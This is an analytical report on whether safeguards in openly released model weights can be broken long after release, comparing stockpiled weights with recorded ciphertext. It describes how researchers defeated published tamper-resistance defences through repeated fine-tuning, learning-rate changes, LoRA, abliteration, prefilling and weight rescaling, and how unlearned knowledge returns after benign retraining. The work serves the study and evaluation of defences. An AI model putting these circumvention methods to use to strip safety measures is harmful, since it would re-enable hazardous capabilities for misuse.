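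Choosing what to keep is also easier for a collector of weights than for someone recording encrypted traffic, who has to guess which connections will matter. The collector can read the developer's description of a model first. On GLM-5.3's page, for example, Z.ai advertises the model's skill at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Running such a model takes expensive hardware, but a collector can put off buying it until there is an attack worth trying.

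### Is anyone stockpiling weights?

No official or scholarly source appears to document any person, company or state keeping weights to break their safeguards later. The case that encrypted traffic is being stored for later decryption is also indirect, but it can draw on Venona and the US rules on keeping encrypted messages, and no comparable evidence has come to light for weights.

Researchers can observe only immediate uses of released weights. 10a Labs found 1,643 projects on GitHub that used models without safeguards. The largest group, 37%, were general chatbots, while cybersecurity tools and document processing made up 16% each. 10a Labs classed a quarter of all the projects as explicitly malicious, meaning that their makers had designed them for purposes such as hacking or fraud. A survey of this kind would miss anyone who was only storing weights, because they would not need to publish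 a project.

A stockpiler would be hard to recognise because many people hold the same files lawfully. Companies keep local copies so that their products don't depend on an outside website. Researchers need the exact version they tested to repeat an experiment, and archivists may want to preserve the weights. Some users prefer an older model to its replacement.

Even a model without safeguards has legitimate uses. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that such models can help with cybersecurity research and with catching criminals. Samuel Hunter, a researcher at a US counterterrorism centre, said police might use one to simulate possible attacks. An investigator who found a drive full of weights would therefore learn very little about the owner's plans, and would have much more reason to suspect a stranger who had spent years recording an embassy's encrypted messages.

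Attackers could plausibly be stockpiling weights, since doing so is cheap and easy to hide, but they have little need to. An encrypted message passes along a cable once, and an adversary who doesn't record it then may never get another chance. But someone who wants to attack GLM-5.3 in 2031 can download it in 2031, if a host still has it. The threat therefore doesn't depend on anyone planning ahead. A person with no interest in AI today could read about a new method in five years and try it on a model that Hugging Face had stored all along.

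Relying on public hosts is still risky, because a site can change its rules or close, and a government can order it to remove a model. There may also be fewer complete copies of the largest models, because few people can run them, and the copies that survive may be heavily compressed. An attacker who wanted the exact original would have good reason to save it on the day of release, especially if the developer seemed likely to withdraw it. WizardLM-2's developer withdrew it within a few hours.

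## Which safeguards leave something in the weights to recover later?

Whoever breaks the encryption on a recorded message gets all of it, so an adversary may be willing to wait decades. Safeguards on released weights differ in how much they leave to recover. Refusal training leaves the dangerous knowledge in place, but attackers can already reach it. Unlearning mostly hides knowledge that is still there. Data filtering leaves little to recover, so an attacker has to get the knowledge from somewhere else. Only encrypted weights contain a complete secret as ciphertext does, and nobody appears to have released a large model in that form.

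### Refusal training

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a huge collection of text. Refusal training comes later and leaves the underlying capability intact, as Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues note in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026).

An attacker therefore needs no new knowledge to undo refusal training, and the thousands of abliterated models on Hugging Face show that many people already can. Some users undo it by accident. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which the maker of GLM-5.3 helped to write, warns that fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets can weaken a model's refusals.

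Lack of money is the only reason an attacker might have to wait. Tse and colleagues note that running and fine-tuning the largest open models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so the risk from those models comes mainly from well-resourced groups. A hobbyist who cannot afford to alter a 744-billion-parameter model could wait for cheaper hardware, but downloading a copy that somebody else has altered would usually be quicker.

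### Unlearning: suppression or removal

Unlearning is meant to remove a chosen subject, such as virology, from a trained model so that the weights no longer encode it. If the weights still encode the subject and the model has only learned not to express it, the subject has been suppressed rather than removed.

An ordinary test can't distinguish knowledge that a safeguard removed from knowledge it only suppressed, because the model answers wrongly in both cases. Training the model further on unrelated material can reveal the difference. If its virology scores recover after it trains on Wikipedia articles about other subjects, the virology must still have been in the weights, because those articles don't teach it.

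In 2024, Deeb and Roger made a model unlearn the business questions in MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and found that fine-tuning it on unrelated subjects such as chemistry brought the answers back. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) recounts that result and describes the same weakness in newer unlearning methods.

The clearest comparison comes from *Deep Ignorance*, by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025). They took models that had learned about hazardous biology and applied circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal activity when a dangerous subject comes up. They also trained models on data with most of that material filtered out. When they fine-tuned both kinds on Wikipedia text, circuit breaking quickly stopped working and the biology scores rose, while the filtered-data models' scores did not change. This difference is hard to explain unless circuit breaking had left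 the knowledge in the weights.

*Erase or Hide?* (2025) attributes the problem to "spurious unlearning neurons", which learn to block the display of the target knowledge but leave the knowledge itself intact. *SoK* (2025), a survey of the field, reports evidence that fine-tuning-based unlearning acts mainly on the network's output layer, and concludes that current methods suppress knowledge more than they erase it. Either account would explain why a little retraining is enough to recover the knowledge, since it would only need to disrupt the suppression.

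*Rethinking Benign Relearning* adds that the form of the retraining text matters more than its topic. If the unlearned material all had the same rigid sentence structure, retraining on unrelated text with a similar structure can bring it back. The paper reports that varying the sentence structure before unlearning consistently reduces this effect. That would help honest users who fine-tune a model, but it doesn't show that the knowledge is gone.

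Compressing a model can undo unlearning. *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment* (2026) lists quantisation, a form of compression, and harmless retraining among the changes known to bring suppressed material back. A user who compresses a downloaded model could therefore restore a dangerous capability without trying to.

Deliberate attacks also take little compute. Roland and colleagues tested an unlearning method that trains a model to give maximally uncertain answers on a subject. About half a million tokens of fine-tuning on that subject reversed most of the effect. According to Casper and colleagues, even methods designed to resist tampering have lasted only several hundred fine-tuning steps when outside teams attacked them.

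An attacker who wants to undo today's unlearning therefore has little reason to wait. That could change if a developer found a form of unlearning that still worked by suppression but that no known attack could undo. The model would pass every test at release with the dangerous knowledge still in its weights, and anyone who kept a copy could wait for a better attack. Of all the safeguards on openly released weights, this one would be the most similar to recorded ciphertext. The developer might also be unable to tell that the knowledge was still there, because attacks would also fail if it had been removed.

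### Deep Ignorance

Data filtering leaves hazardous material out of the training data, so developers don't have to remove the knowledge afterwards. O'Brien and colleagues at the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford ran the most thorough test of it so far on language models. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one model on all the data and the others on versions without most of the material on hazardous biology.

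The filter used a list of technical terms drawn from 24,453 scientific documents on subjects related to biological threats. It flagged any training document that contained at least two of those terms. In the stronger version of the filter, the team discarded every flagged document, which removed between 8% and 9% of the collection. In the weaker version, a small language model reviewed some of the flagged documents and let the harmless ones through. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model.

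To measure what the models knew, the team used WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological weapons but harmless in itself. A model can score 46% by always choosing the longest answer, compared with 25% by guessing at random, so the team dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also made a harder version that asked a model to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives. The filtered models scored about as well as chance on that version and showed no loss of general knowledge.

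The team then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on the kind of text that the filter had removed. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as the safeguards the team had added after training. The team could find no attack as large in comparable work.

Filtering failed when the researchers put the information in the prompt. They wrote 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers and gave each model the relevant summary with each question. The filtered models answered well because they could still reason about a text on a subject they had not been trained on. Circuit breaking did stop models from using the summaries, and combining it with filtering gave better protection than either method alone. But no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

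O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right paper to give the model could also read it. That is a fair point about a single fact, but it is less reassuring for a task that involves combining many papers, where a model might save a novice months of work. Casper and colleagues note that nobody has directly tested how much worse a large model does at such work when it lacks knowledge of the field.

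Filtering also works only for harms that depend on precise knowledge found in a small share of documents. O'Brien and colleagues found that it did not reliably stop models from using toxic language or helping with harmful requests, since neither requires special facts. Their models were also weaker than other open models of the same size. Scoring well on WMDP-Bio also takes far less ability than making a weapon.

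### What a later attacker would have to add

No computer can recover material from a model's weights if that material was filtered out of its training data. An attacker must already have the material, or be able to get it, and then train the model on it. By contrast, someone who uses a quantum computer to decrypt a recorded message doesn't need to know anything about the message's contents beforehand.

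O'Brien and colleagues think obtaining the missing material may be the attacker's main difficulty. WMDP's makers spent over $200,000 on its datasets and tests, which cover only harmless stand-ins for hazardous material. The hazardous material itself would probably take more expertise to assemble. On this view, waiting helps the attacker mainly if the missing knowledge becomes easier to find or if new training methods need less of it.

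Filtered weights contain no hidden answer to recover, but they still save the attacker a great deal of work. Three hundred million tokens is about 0.06% of the text that the 6.9-billion-parameter models had trained on. The model has already learned language and much of ordinary biology, which is most of what it needs to learn the missing subject.

Where the missing data are public, filtering gives much weaker protection. Developers of open biological models already rely on it, and both Evo 2 and ESM3-open were trained without viral material. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models that learn patterns in protein sequences as a language model learns patterns in text. The models had between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, and some were trained with viral proteins and some without.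 The filtered models did worse on viral proteins and about as well as the others on everything else. Fine-tuning on the missing protein families restored almost all of the lost performance, for at most about $80 of computing. The team took the sequences from a standard scientific database, so an attacker would not need to assemble them.

Small language models also relearn quickly. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject and filtered it out of the training data. They measured how much medical text an attacker needed to bring the model's prediction error on such text down to that of an unfiltered model. For a model with about a billion parameters, the attacker needed 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel. Applying a standard unlearning method to the filtered model raised this only to 150,000.

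Their own method raised it to 2.09 million tokens, about 20 times the figure for filtering. While training the model on ordinary text, they regularly added a step that made its medical predictions worse. The advantage over filtering grew with model size, from about three times in the smallest model to 20 times in the largest. The method did some damage to the model's knowledge of biology, the closest subject they wanted to keep. Even 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the largest model's pretraining data.

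Glarou and Jaggi's figure of 100,000 tokens is far below the 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two teams measured different things. A model can get better at predicting medical papers partly by picking up their style, whereas answering quiz questions requires particular facts. Glarou and Jaggi also let the attacker choose the most efficient training schedule for each model. Comparisons within each study are therefore more reliable than comparing the two totals. In *Deep Ignorance*, filtering outlasted the safeguards added after training. Glarou and Jaggi applied unlearning to a model they had already filtered, so their figures don't show which of the two methods lasts longer when used alone.

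In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tested unlearning and data filtering separately as ways to remove biology from a small model trained on English Wikipedia. Relearning biology took 13 million tokens after unlearning and 85 to 92 million after filtering.

### Does slow relearning prove that the knowledge is missing?

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, dispute the explanation for the *Deep Ignorance* results. They took two of the published models, one trained on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, and rescaled some of the weights without changing any output. Rescaling requires no extra data or training, but it changes how quickly a model learns.

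They then trained the models on questions from WMDP-Bio for 293 steps. Without rescaling, the filtered model reached 58.5% on the questions it had practised and the unfiltered model reached 68.9%. After rescaling, the filtered model reached 69.3%. They also slowed the unfiltered model, which had seen all the hazardous text, until it needed more steps than the filtered one to reach 60%. They conclude that filtering may give little or no tamper resistance once one allows for this effect.

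The results on new questions were less dramatic. The unfiltered model scored 60.0%, the filtered model 45.3% and the rescaled filtered model 54.0%, so rescaling closed a little over half the gap. Practised questions are a poor measure because a model can memorise the answers. The attack was also short, with three runs of each kind, whereas O'Brien and colleagues trained for much longer on scientific text.

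The mathematical part of the paper is more general. Rosati and colleagues use mutual information to measure how much the weights reveal about the removed data, with zero meaning they reveal nothing. They construct a simple model for which this measure is exactly zero, but which still learns the forbidden task in one training step. So even if a developer removes every trace of the dangerous material, the model may still relearn it quickly.

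The comparison with ciphertext still fails, because the rescaled model had to learn from WMDP-Bio's questions and answers. But the result makes step counts weak evidence about what the weights contain. Slow relearning may reflect how a developer happened to store the weights, and fast relearning may only mean that the model learns new material quickly. The test with unrelated Wikipedia text avoids this weakness because the text contains none of the missing facts.

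### Could a larger model work out what the filter left out?

A filter removes documents about a subject, but a model may still be able to infer the subject from the rest of its training data. Casper and colleagues cite research in which language models combined scattered hints in their training data into general knowledge that no single document stated. They leave open whether dangerous capabilities could emerge this way from filtered data. If so, weights trained on that data might contain more than their developer believes.

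Filters also miss some of what they are meant to remove. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, recall that GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, learned some basic French from scattered quotations in English documents. They therefore filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents, again with medicine as the subject to exclude. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text no better than an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Filtering whole documents had a smaller effect, equivalent to training with about one-thirtieth of the computing power.

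In these experiments, the performance gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened as the models grew. Rathi and Radford found this for medical performance. Roland and colleagues found it for several subjects in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. They suggest that small models improve mostly by learning how language works in general, which they can do from any text. Larger models go on to learn the details of each subject, and filtering removes those details from the training data.

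A filtered model can keep improving even as the gap between it and an unfiltered one widens. Maiwald and colleagues had protein models predict how mutations affect a protein, then compared the predictions with laboratory results. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the filtered ones improved about 36% as much as the unfiltered ones on viral proteins (with a margin of error from 13% to 60%) and 99% as much on other proteins. The filtered models had therefore learned something about viruses from non-viral proteins. Some of that may have come from close relatives of viral proteins, which this version of the filter left in.

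On this evidence, a larger model can infer part of what a filter removes, but much less than it would learn from training on the removed data. The largest model tested had 5 billion parameters, while GLM-5.3 has about 744 billion. The tests also measured prediction errors and short answers, which are a weak guide to what a capable model could work out through long reasoning. Casper and colleagues report that filtering appeared ineffective in one case, gpt-oss, so a developer can't assume a filter has worked without testing the model.

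The objection is weaker for an attacker with an old copy, because archived weights don't grow. The attacker could only give the old model better tools or more time to reason. If that were enough to reconstruct the missing knowledge, the model would have held a recoverable secret after all, because it contained premises from which nobody had yet drawn the conclusion.

### Withholding part of the model

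With filtering, a developer must choose between a model with virology knowledge and one without it, or pay to train both. Several researchers have tried to confine knowledge of a subject to one part of the network so that the developer can leave that part out of a release.

Roland and colleagues built models with a shared core and a small module for each sensitive subject. In their main experiment, the subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a specialised programming language. Training on virology papers always updated the virology module but updated the core only some of the time. The researchers could then switch off the virology module, and the remaining model performed much like one trained without the virology papers. One training run gave them the equivalent of five differently filtered models, using a fifth of the compute needed to train the five separately.

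The reduced model resisted fine-tuning about as well as a filtered one and considerably better than one that had undergone unlearning. The attack used only about half a million tokens, and the researchers expect a larger one to recover part of the capability. They suggest developers could delete the sensitive modules before an open release. They have not tried the method on a frontier model or checked how it interacts with the training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

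The modular approach works better than filtering when labels are incomplete. Roland and colleagues repeated the experiment with labels on only half the training data. On the excluded subjects, the filtered model then did as well as an ordinary model 85% of the way through training, while the modular model did as well as one 60% of the way through. Once a module has begun to specialise in virology, it seems to absorb much of what the model learns from unlabelled virology papers too.

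Shilov and colleagues reached a similar result with a different design. They reserved some of the network's existing parameters for biology and set them to zero after training. Relearning biology then took 92 million tokens, the same as with the stricter of their two filters. The method made training on general knowledge about 6% less efficient.

Unlike a filter, this method can leave the developer with a secret to protect. A company that wants to offer virology capabilities to vetted laboratories has to keep the virology module. In experiments by Roland and colleagues, turning a module back on restored the capability in full. If someone stole such a module years after the release, anyone with a copy of the public core could attach it, and the developer could do nothing about those copies. The module would then work much like a decryption key. Better computers would help an attacker find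 the key to a public-key cipher but not the module, so the attacker would be waiting for a theft or a leak. A developer with no further use for the module could remove this risk by destroying it.

### Encrypted weights

A developer can encrypt a weights file like any other file. The encrypted file contains the complete model, and whoever obtains the key gets every capability at once. This is the only case in which an attacker could literally store the weights now and decrypt them later.

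Whether a quantum computer would help a thief depends on how the developer handles the key. A symmetric cipher with an n-bit key has 2^n possible keys. Grover's algorithm, the best general quantum method for searching them, needs about 2^(n/2) steps. For a 128-bit key, that is about 2^64 steps, which is a concern in theory, but the steps are slow and hard to divide among machines. A 256-bit key still requires about 2^128 steps, far beyond any foreseeable computer. A thief who copies an encrypted hard drive without the key therefore gains almost nothing by waiting for quantum hardware.

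Moving the file is riskier, because the exchange that sets the session key may rely on RSA or elliptic curves. In that case, an eavesdropper who records a transfer between two data centres could decrypt it later. A stored file has the same weakness if its owner encrypted the file's key with RSA and kept the encrypted key beside the file.

Weights would be an attractive target for such an eavesdropper, because an hour of quantum computing used to decrypt the right transfer could reveal an entire unreleased model, whereas the same hour used on an ordinary web session might reveal only a shopping basket. An eavesdropper has no reason to intercept a model that anyone can download.

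A developer could also release a model to the public in encrypted form, letting users run it without being able to read its weights. Homomorphic encryption would allow this, but so far only for small models. Researchers have developed the technique mainly to keep users' data private, and Casper and colleagues doubt that it will suit more than niche uses. Most current schemes depend on lattice problems, as ML-KEM does, so no known quantum algorithm breaks them efficiently. An archivist who kept such a release would need an advance in mathematics or a leak of the developer's key to recover the weights.

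Two related proposals also withhold something from users. Hardware locking ties a model to certified secure chips, so an attacker would wait for a flaw in the chips. Split deployment gives users most of the network and keeps the remaining layers on the developer's servers. Casper and colleagues note that attackers can already reconstruct small hidden parts of small models, and that nobody knows how much harder this becomes as size increases. They regard all these arrangements as possible steps before an open release, since none of them lets users run the full model independently.

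| Safeguard | What remains in the weights | What an attacker would be waiting for |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | The full capability | Usually nothing; for the largest models, cheaper hardware |
| Unlearning | Much of the knowledge, in suppressed form | Nothing with current methods; a new attack if a stronger method holds at release |
| Data filtering | General ability, related knowledge and whatever the filter missed | The missing material, or training methods that need less of it |
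| Withheld module | The shared core of the model | A theft or leak of the module, or the missing material |
| Encryption | The complete model, unreadable without the key | The key, or a way to break the cipher or the key exchange |

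## How long have published safeguards withstood new attacks?

Since 2024, several research teams have published safeguards designed to survive tampering. Of the six with the clearest dates, four failed a published test within six months. But the attacks that beat them were rarely new, so most of these intervals measure how long it took someone to try a known attack.

### How TAR trains a model to resist

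Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues introduced TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance) in August 2024 in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. The developer starts with an ordinary safeguard, such as unlearning hazardous biology, then trains the model in rounds. In each round, a simulated attacker fine-tunes the model to restore the removed knowledge. The developer measures how much came back, then adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would recover less. One experiment ran for 750 rounds.

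In symbols, the developer looks for weights θ that make this total as small as possible:

λ₁ × E[L_tamper(attack(θ))] + λ₂ × L_retain(θ)

Here attack(θ) is the model after tampering, and L_tamper is a penalty that grows as the tampered model becomes more dangerous. E is the average over the simulated attacks. L_retain is a penalty for losing ordinary abilities, and the two λ values weight the two penalties. Without L_retain, the developer could defeat every attack by filling the weights with random noise, but the model would then be useless.

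The choice of L_tamper mattered a great deal. When the team rewarded the developer for large prediction errors in the attacker's copy, the errors rose sharply during the first few steps of the attack and then fell again, so an attacker who kept going got past the safeguard. Rewarding uncertainty in the copy's predictions worked better, and eventually held the simulated attacker back for the whole run.

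Tamirisa and colleagues tested the finished models against 28 attacks of up to 5,000 fine-tuning steps. They assumed that no attacker would spend a large fraction of what it cost to train the model, since such an attacker could train one without safeguards. In an early abstract, they claimed that attackers could not remove the safeguards "even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning". In the version published in 2025 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, they claimed this only for hundreds of steps.

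### Small changes to the test

Four months after TAR appeared, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) at Princeton and Google retested it, along with an older defence, RepNoise, in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They used the models that the original teams had released, and mostly the kinds of attack that those teams said their defences could resist.

RepNoise, dated May 2024 in the references of *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026), trains a model so that harmful questions produce internal activity close to random noise. Its developers reported that the model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. But their test used the examples in the same order every time, so it always gave the same result. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran the attack five times. They tried three learning rates,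 which set how far each training step moves the weights. At two of them, the most successful attack left the defended model almost as harmful as an undefended one.

TAR also failed when attacks were repeated. Its developers had reported three attacks on a model that had unlearned hazardous biology. Two failed completely, and the third raised the model's score on WMDP-Bio to about 45%, where guessing gives 25%. Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times, and the best run of every attack scored above 60%, compared with about 70% for the original model before unlearning. The failures that the developers reported were genuine and fell within the range of results that Qi and colleagues saw, but an attacker can repeat an attack and keep only the best run.

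Other small changes made the attacks more reliable. A widely used public package for fine-tuning worked better than the software the developers had written themselves, and a training schedule that started more gently succeeded consistently. Qi and colleagues plotted the progress of an attack and saw that TAR made the first few steps of fine-tuning so unstable that they damaged the model. A gentler start avoided the damage. Tamirisa and colleagues had met a similar problem during development, when their first penalty impeded the attacker only in the early steps.

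The first released TAR model scored about 25% when it had to pick a letter straight away, but above 45%, without any tampering, when the researchers asked the same questions in the model's normal chat format and read its full answers. The developers released a second version that fixed this, explaining that biology text had accidentally been included in the data meant to preserve the model's other abilities. However, the new version often answered harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" with nonsense. It scored 4.8% on a test of school mathematics problems, compared with 74.4% for the undefended model.

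Qi and colleagues also criticised TAR's developers for averaging their results over all 28 attacks. In the biology tests, 20 of these were the same kind of fine-tuning on the same dataset with different settings. Only two used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses less computing power because it trains only a small set of added weights. TAR's developers had reported that LoRA largely broke the defence, but two failures hardly affect an average of 28. For a model that anyone can download, the worst result is a better guide than the average, because attackers can choose their method.

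Qi and colleagues acknowledge that the two defences may still make attacks harder in some cases, and that later versions may work better.

### Wider tests in 2026

By 2026 researchers were testing many defences at once. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) attacked ten earlier defences at up to five learning rates and counted the fine-tuning steps it took to bring each model above 60% on WMDP-Bio. Domenic Rosati had also led the work on RepNoise.

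At the lowest learning rate, the model protected by TAR scored 30.7% after 510 steps, barely above its initial 29.0%. A tester who tried only that rate would have concluded that TAR still worked. At the highest rate, the model passed 60% in an average of 66 steps, compared with 33 for RepNoise and 10 for a standard model with no defence. TAR therefore slowed the attack by dozens of steps, rather than the thousands in the early abstract. Data filtering lasted longest among the earlier defences, at 126 steps.

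*TamperBench*, a public set of tests, automates the search for effective attack settings. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) used it to test nine attacks on 21 open-weight models, five of which had added defences. For each model and attack, they tried 40 combinations of settings and kept the one that made the model most harmful without lowering its score on a general knowledge test by more than 10%. They rated harmfulness from 0 to 1 according to whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was. Every model scored above 0.74 after at least one attack.

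TAR reduced the worst result by 0.12 compared with the undefended model, the largest improvement the team singled out among the five defences. But before any attack, it cut the model's score on the knowledge test from about 45% to 18%. Some of that drop came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers.

Hossain and colleagues then applied seven published defences to three models. Four of the seven changed average harmfulness after a malicious attack by no more than 0.04 on two of those models. Two others severely damaged the Llama models they were meant to protect, which could still be made harmful. Results were better against a much weaker attack, limited to 64 steps and a dataset in which only 2% of the examples were harmful. With well-chosen settings, a defence called Booster reduced harmfulness on one model from 0.56 to 0.07. A defence like this could help a company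 that fine-tunes a model on data containing a few harmful examples, but it would not stop someone who meant to remove the safeguard.

Most of the tested models had 8 billion parameters or fewer. In preliminary tests on models with 32 billion and 70 billion parameters, the attacks worked about as well or better. *TamperBench* measures refusals, so its results do not apply to data filtering.

### Attacks that need no fine-tuning

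TAR and most of its successors try to make fine-tuning fail, but an attacker may not need to fine-tune. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (May 2026), Kuo, Smith and Yadav tested two older methods on TAR and on SEAM, a 2025 defence that links harmful and harmless learning so that fine-tuning for harm also ruins the model's general abilities. The methods were abliteration, which thousands of models on Hugging Face had already undergone, and prefilling, in which the user supplies the opening words of the model's answer.

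The table gives the share of harmful requests that an 8-billion-parameter model answered, before and after abliteration, on three standard sets of requests.

| Request set | No added defence | SEAM | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 13% to 85% | 2% to 73% | 5% to 26% |
| AdvBench | 5% to 97% | 0% to 96% | 4% to 62% |
| HarmBench | 7% to 97% | 1% to 93% | 29% to 33% |

SEAM made almost no difference on two of the three sets. Its self-destruct mechanism depends on the attacker fine-tuning the model, which abliteration doesn't require. TAR did noticeably better, although Kuo and colleagues tested the version meant to preserve refusals, for which its developers had reported only marginal success. Prefilling on its own had a modest effect.

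The abstract summarizes the attacks as raising success from below 10% to between 16% and 96%, but the TAR model answered 29% of HarmBench requests before any attack. The paper also gives two figures for how well TAR held up on HarmBench after abliteration, 33% in one table and 77% in another, for what appears to be the same search. The SEAM results match in both tables.

In these percentages, a request counts as answered if any of 96 variations of the attack succeeded. Trying only ten variations, chosen in advance on a separate set of requests, was on average 85% as successful as trying all 96.

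Kuo and colleagues also proposed a remedy that adds simulated abliteration to the training, just as TAR adds simulated fine-tuning. They report that it reduces the success of both attacks by 10% to 20%. Even if those figures are percentage points, a reduction of that size would leave abliteration working against SEAM on more than half of the requests in every set.

*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a paper at ICML 2026, also argues that testing safeguards only against fine-tuning is not enough, because people who run a model on their own machines can manipulate its prompts or internal activity with far fewer resources than they would need to retrain it.

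### The intervals

The table below shows the months between the first public version of each defence and the earliest published failure found, though some defences may have failed earlier. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues proposed SpecDef in the same paper in which they tested the earlier defences.

| Safeguard | Published | What its developers claimed | First published failure | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
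| RepNoise | May 2024 | Over 90% refusal after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples | August 2024, when TAR's developers tried a wider set of fine-tuning attacks | 3 months |
| TAR | August 2024 | Resistance to up to 5,000 fine-tuning steps | December 2024, when Qi and colleagues repeated the attacks and varied the settings | 4 months |
| Booster | September 2024 | Less harm from fine-tuning, with a weaker attacker in mind | February 2026, when Hossain and colleagues searched for the best attack settings | 17 months |
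| SEAM | 2025 | Harmful fine-tuning ruins the model | May 2026, when Kuo and colleagues used abliteration | 5 to 16 months |
| Data filtering in *Deep Ignorance* | August 2025 | Resistance to up to 10,000 fine-tuning steps | February 2026, when Rosati and colleagues used a higher learning rate | 6 months |
| SpecDef | February 2026 | Ordinary fine-tuning breaks the model before it learns | February 2026, in the same paper | None |

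The median safeguard lasted about five months, but that figure depends on some doubtful decisions about what counts as failure. Booster's developers never said it would stop a full-strength attack. Counting data filtering as a failure is also disputable, because the team that defeated it in 126 steps set up its attack differently from O'Brien and colleagues, and because filtering still outlasted the other earlier defences in that team's test.

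A stricter count would reduce several intervals to zero, because four of the six defences were described in papers that also reported a way past them. RepNoise's developers acknowledged that high learning rates could break it, and TAR's developers reported that LoRA attacks succeeded against it. O'Brien and colleagues showed that a filtered model could use hazardous information supplied in the prompt. The SpecDef paper also described a way past its own defence.

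The sample of six is also small and selective. Hossain and colleagues say that researchers have proposed dozens of defences in recent years. Those that attract attacks tend to be well known and have weights that outsiders can download. A team that tries to break a defence and fails has less to publish than one that succeeds, which makes the record look worse than it should. Untested defences bias the record in the other direction, because they count as unbroken even though nobody has attacked them.

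New defences haven't been public long enough to show whether they last. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (September 2026) describes a defence meant to stop a model from acquiring a chosen capability through later training on clean data, while keeping the model's normal usefulness. Even if no attack has broken it since then, it has lasted only two months, which is less time than TAR lasted.

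Outside assessments don't suggest that the newer defences withstand attacks for longer. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published in August 2026, repeats the figure of several hundred steps from the 2025 version of the review by Casper and colleagues, so it is not independent confirmation.

### Untried attacks and new ones

For somebody storing a model, the reason a safeguard failed matters more than the date. The attacker has to wait if the attack depends on a new discovery, but could have used an existing method on the day of release.

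Most of the failures in the table belong to the latter group. Shuffling data, repeating a run and changing the learning rate were routine long before 2024. Researchers described abliteration in 2024, and Hugging Face hosted hundreds of abliterated models that year, before SEAM existed. Someone who downloaded the TAR model in August 2024 could have broken it that month with the methods Qi and colleagues published in December, so the four-month interval is how long it took a second team to check.

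In October 2026, 14 months after the release of a filtered model, Rosati and colleagues used rescaling to speed up relearning in it. This is the closest thing to a new invention, because although the mathematics was years old, using it to attack data filtering appears to be new. The method against SpecDef is also new, but its inventors designed it together with the defence.

None of the six safeguards passed a thorough search for attacks and then failed years later against an attack its testers could not have tried. Such a failure would most closely resemble the later decryption of recorded ciphertext, but there has been little time for one to occur, since the oldest safeguard dates from 2024 and thorough searches only became common in 2026.

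Known methods may also cause the next failures. Casper and colleagues point out that a user can give a model search tools to find information it lacks, and that no tamper-resistant safeguard yet addresses this.

Better tests should make the time between a safeguard's publication and its defeat more informative in future. *TamperTest*, a framework presented at ICLR in 2026, measures a model throughout an attack instead of only before and after it. If developers routinely run searches like those in *TamperBench* before they publish, they will find the weak defences themselves, and a defence that is broken later is more likely to have been broken by a new attack.

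### Is there a hard problem underneath?

Someone who publishes an encryption scheme has to state what problem an attacker would need to solve. For RSA, that problem is factoring. Nobody has proved that factoring is hard for ordinary computers, but mathematicians had worked on it for centuries before RSA appeared in 1977, and codebreakers have been attacking RSA itself since then. Researchers can estimate how many operations the best known method takes, and users choose keys long enough to make that attack impractical. Public research also gives defenders time to prepare. Peter Shor published his quantum factoring algorithm in 1994, and no existing quantum computer can run it against the RSA keys now in use.

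An equivalent guarantee for a safeguard would be a minimum number of steps that any attack in a stated family would need. Rosati and colleagues call this a certificate. It is calculated from some property of the released weights and must hold for even the fastest attack, however the attacker rearranges the weights beforehand. Their example of a model that relearned a forbidden task in one step rules out a certificate based only on how much the weights reveal about the removed data.

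SpecDef is the nearest that anyone in this record has come to a certificate. It relies on the fact that fine-tuning is slower when the error changes direction sharply as the weights move, a property called curvature. In a favourable case, the number of steps k that the best standard method needs is

k ≥ √(2LD² / ε) − 1

L is the greatest curvature, D is the distance from the released weights to the ones the attacker wants, and ε is the remaining error the attacker will accept. The defender can't increase D much, because most useful targets lie close to the weights of a well-trained model. But raising L by a factor of 10,000 makes the attack take about 100 times as many steps.

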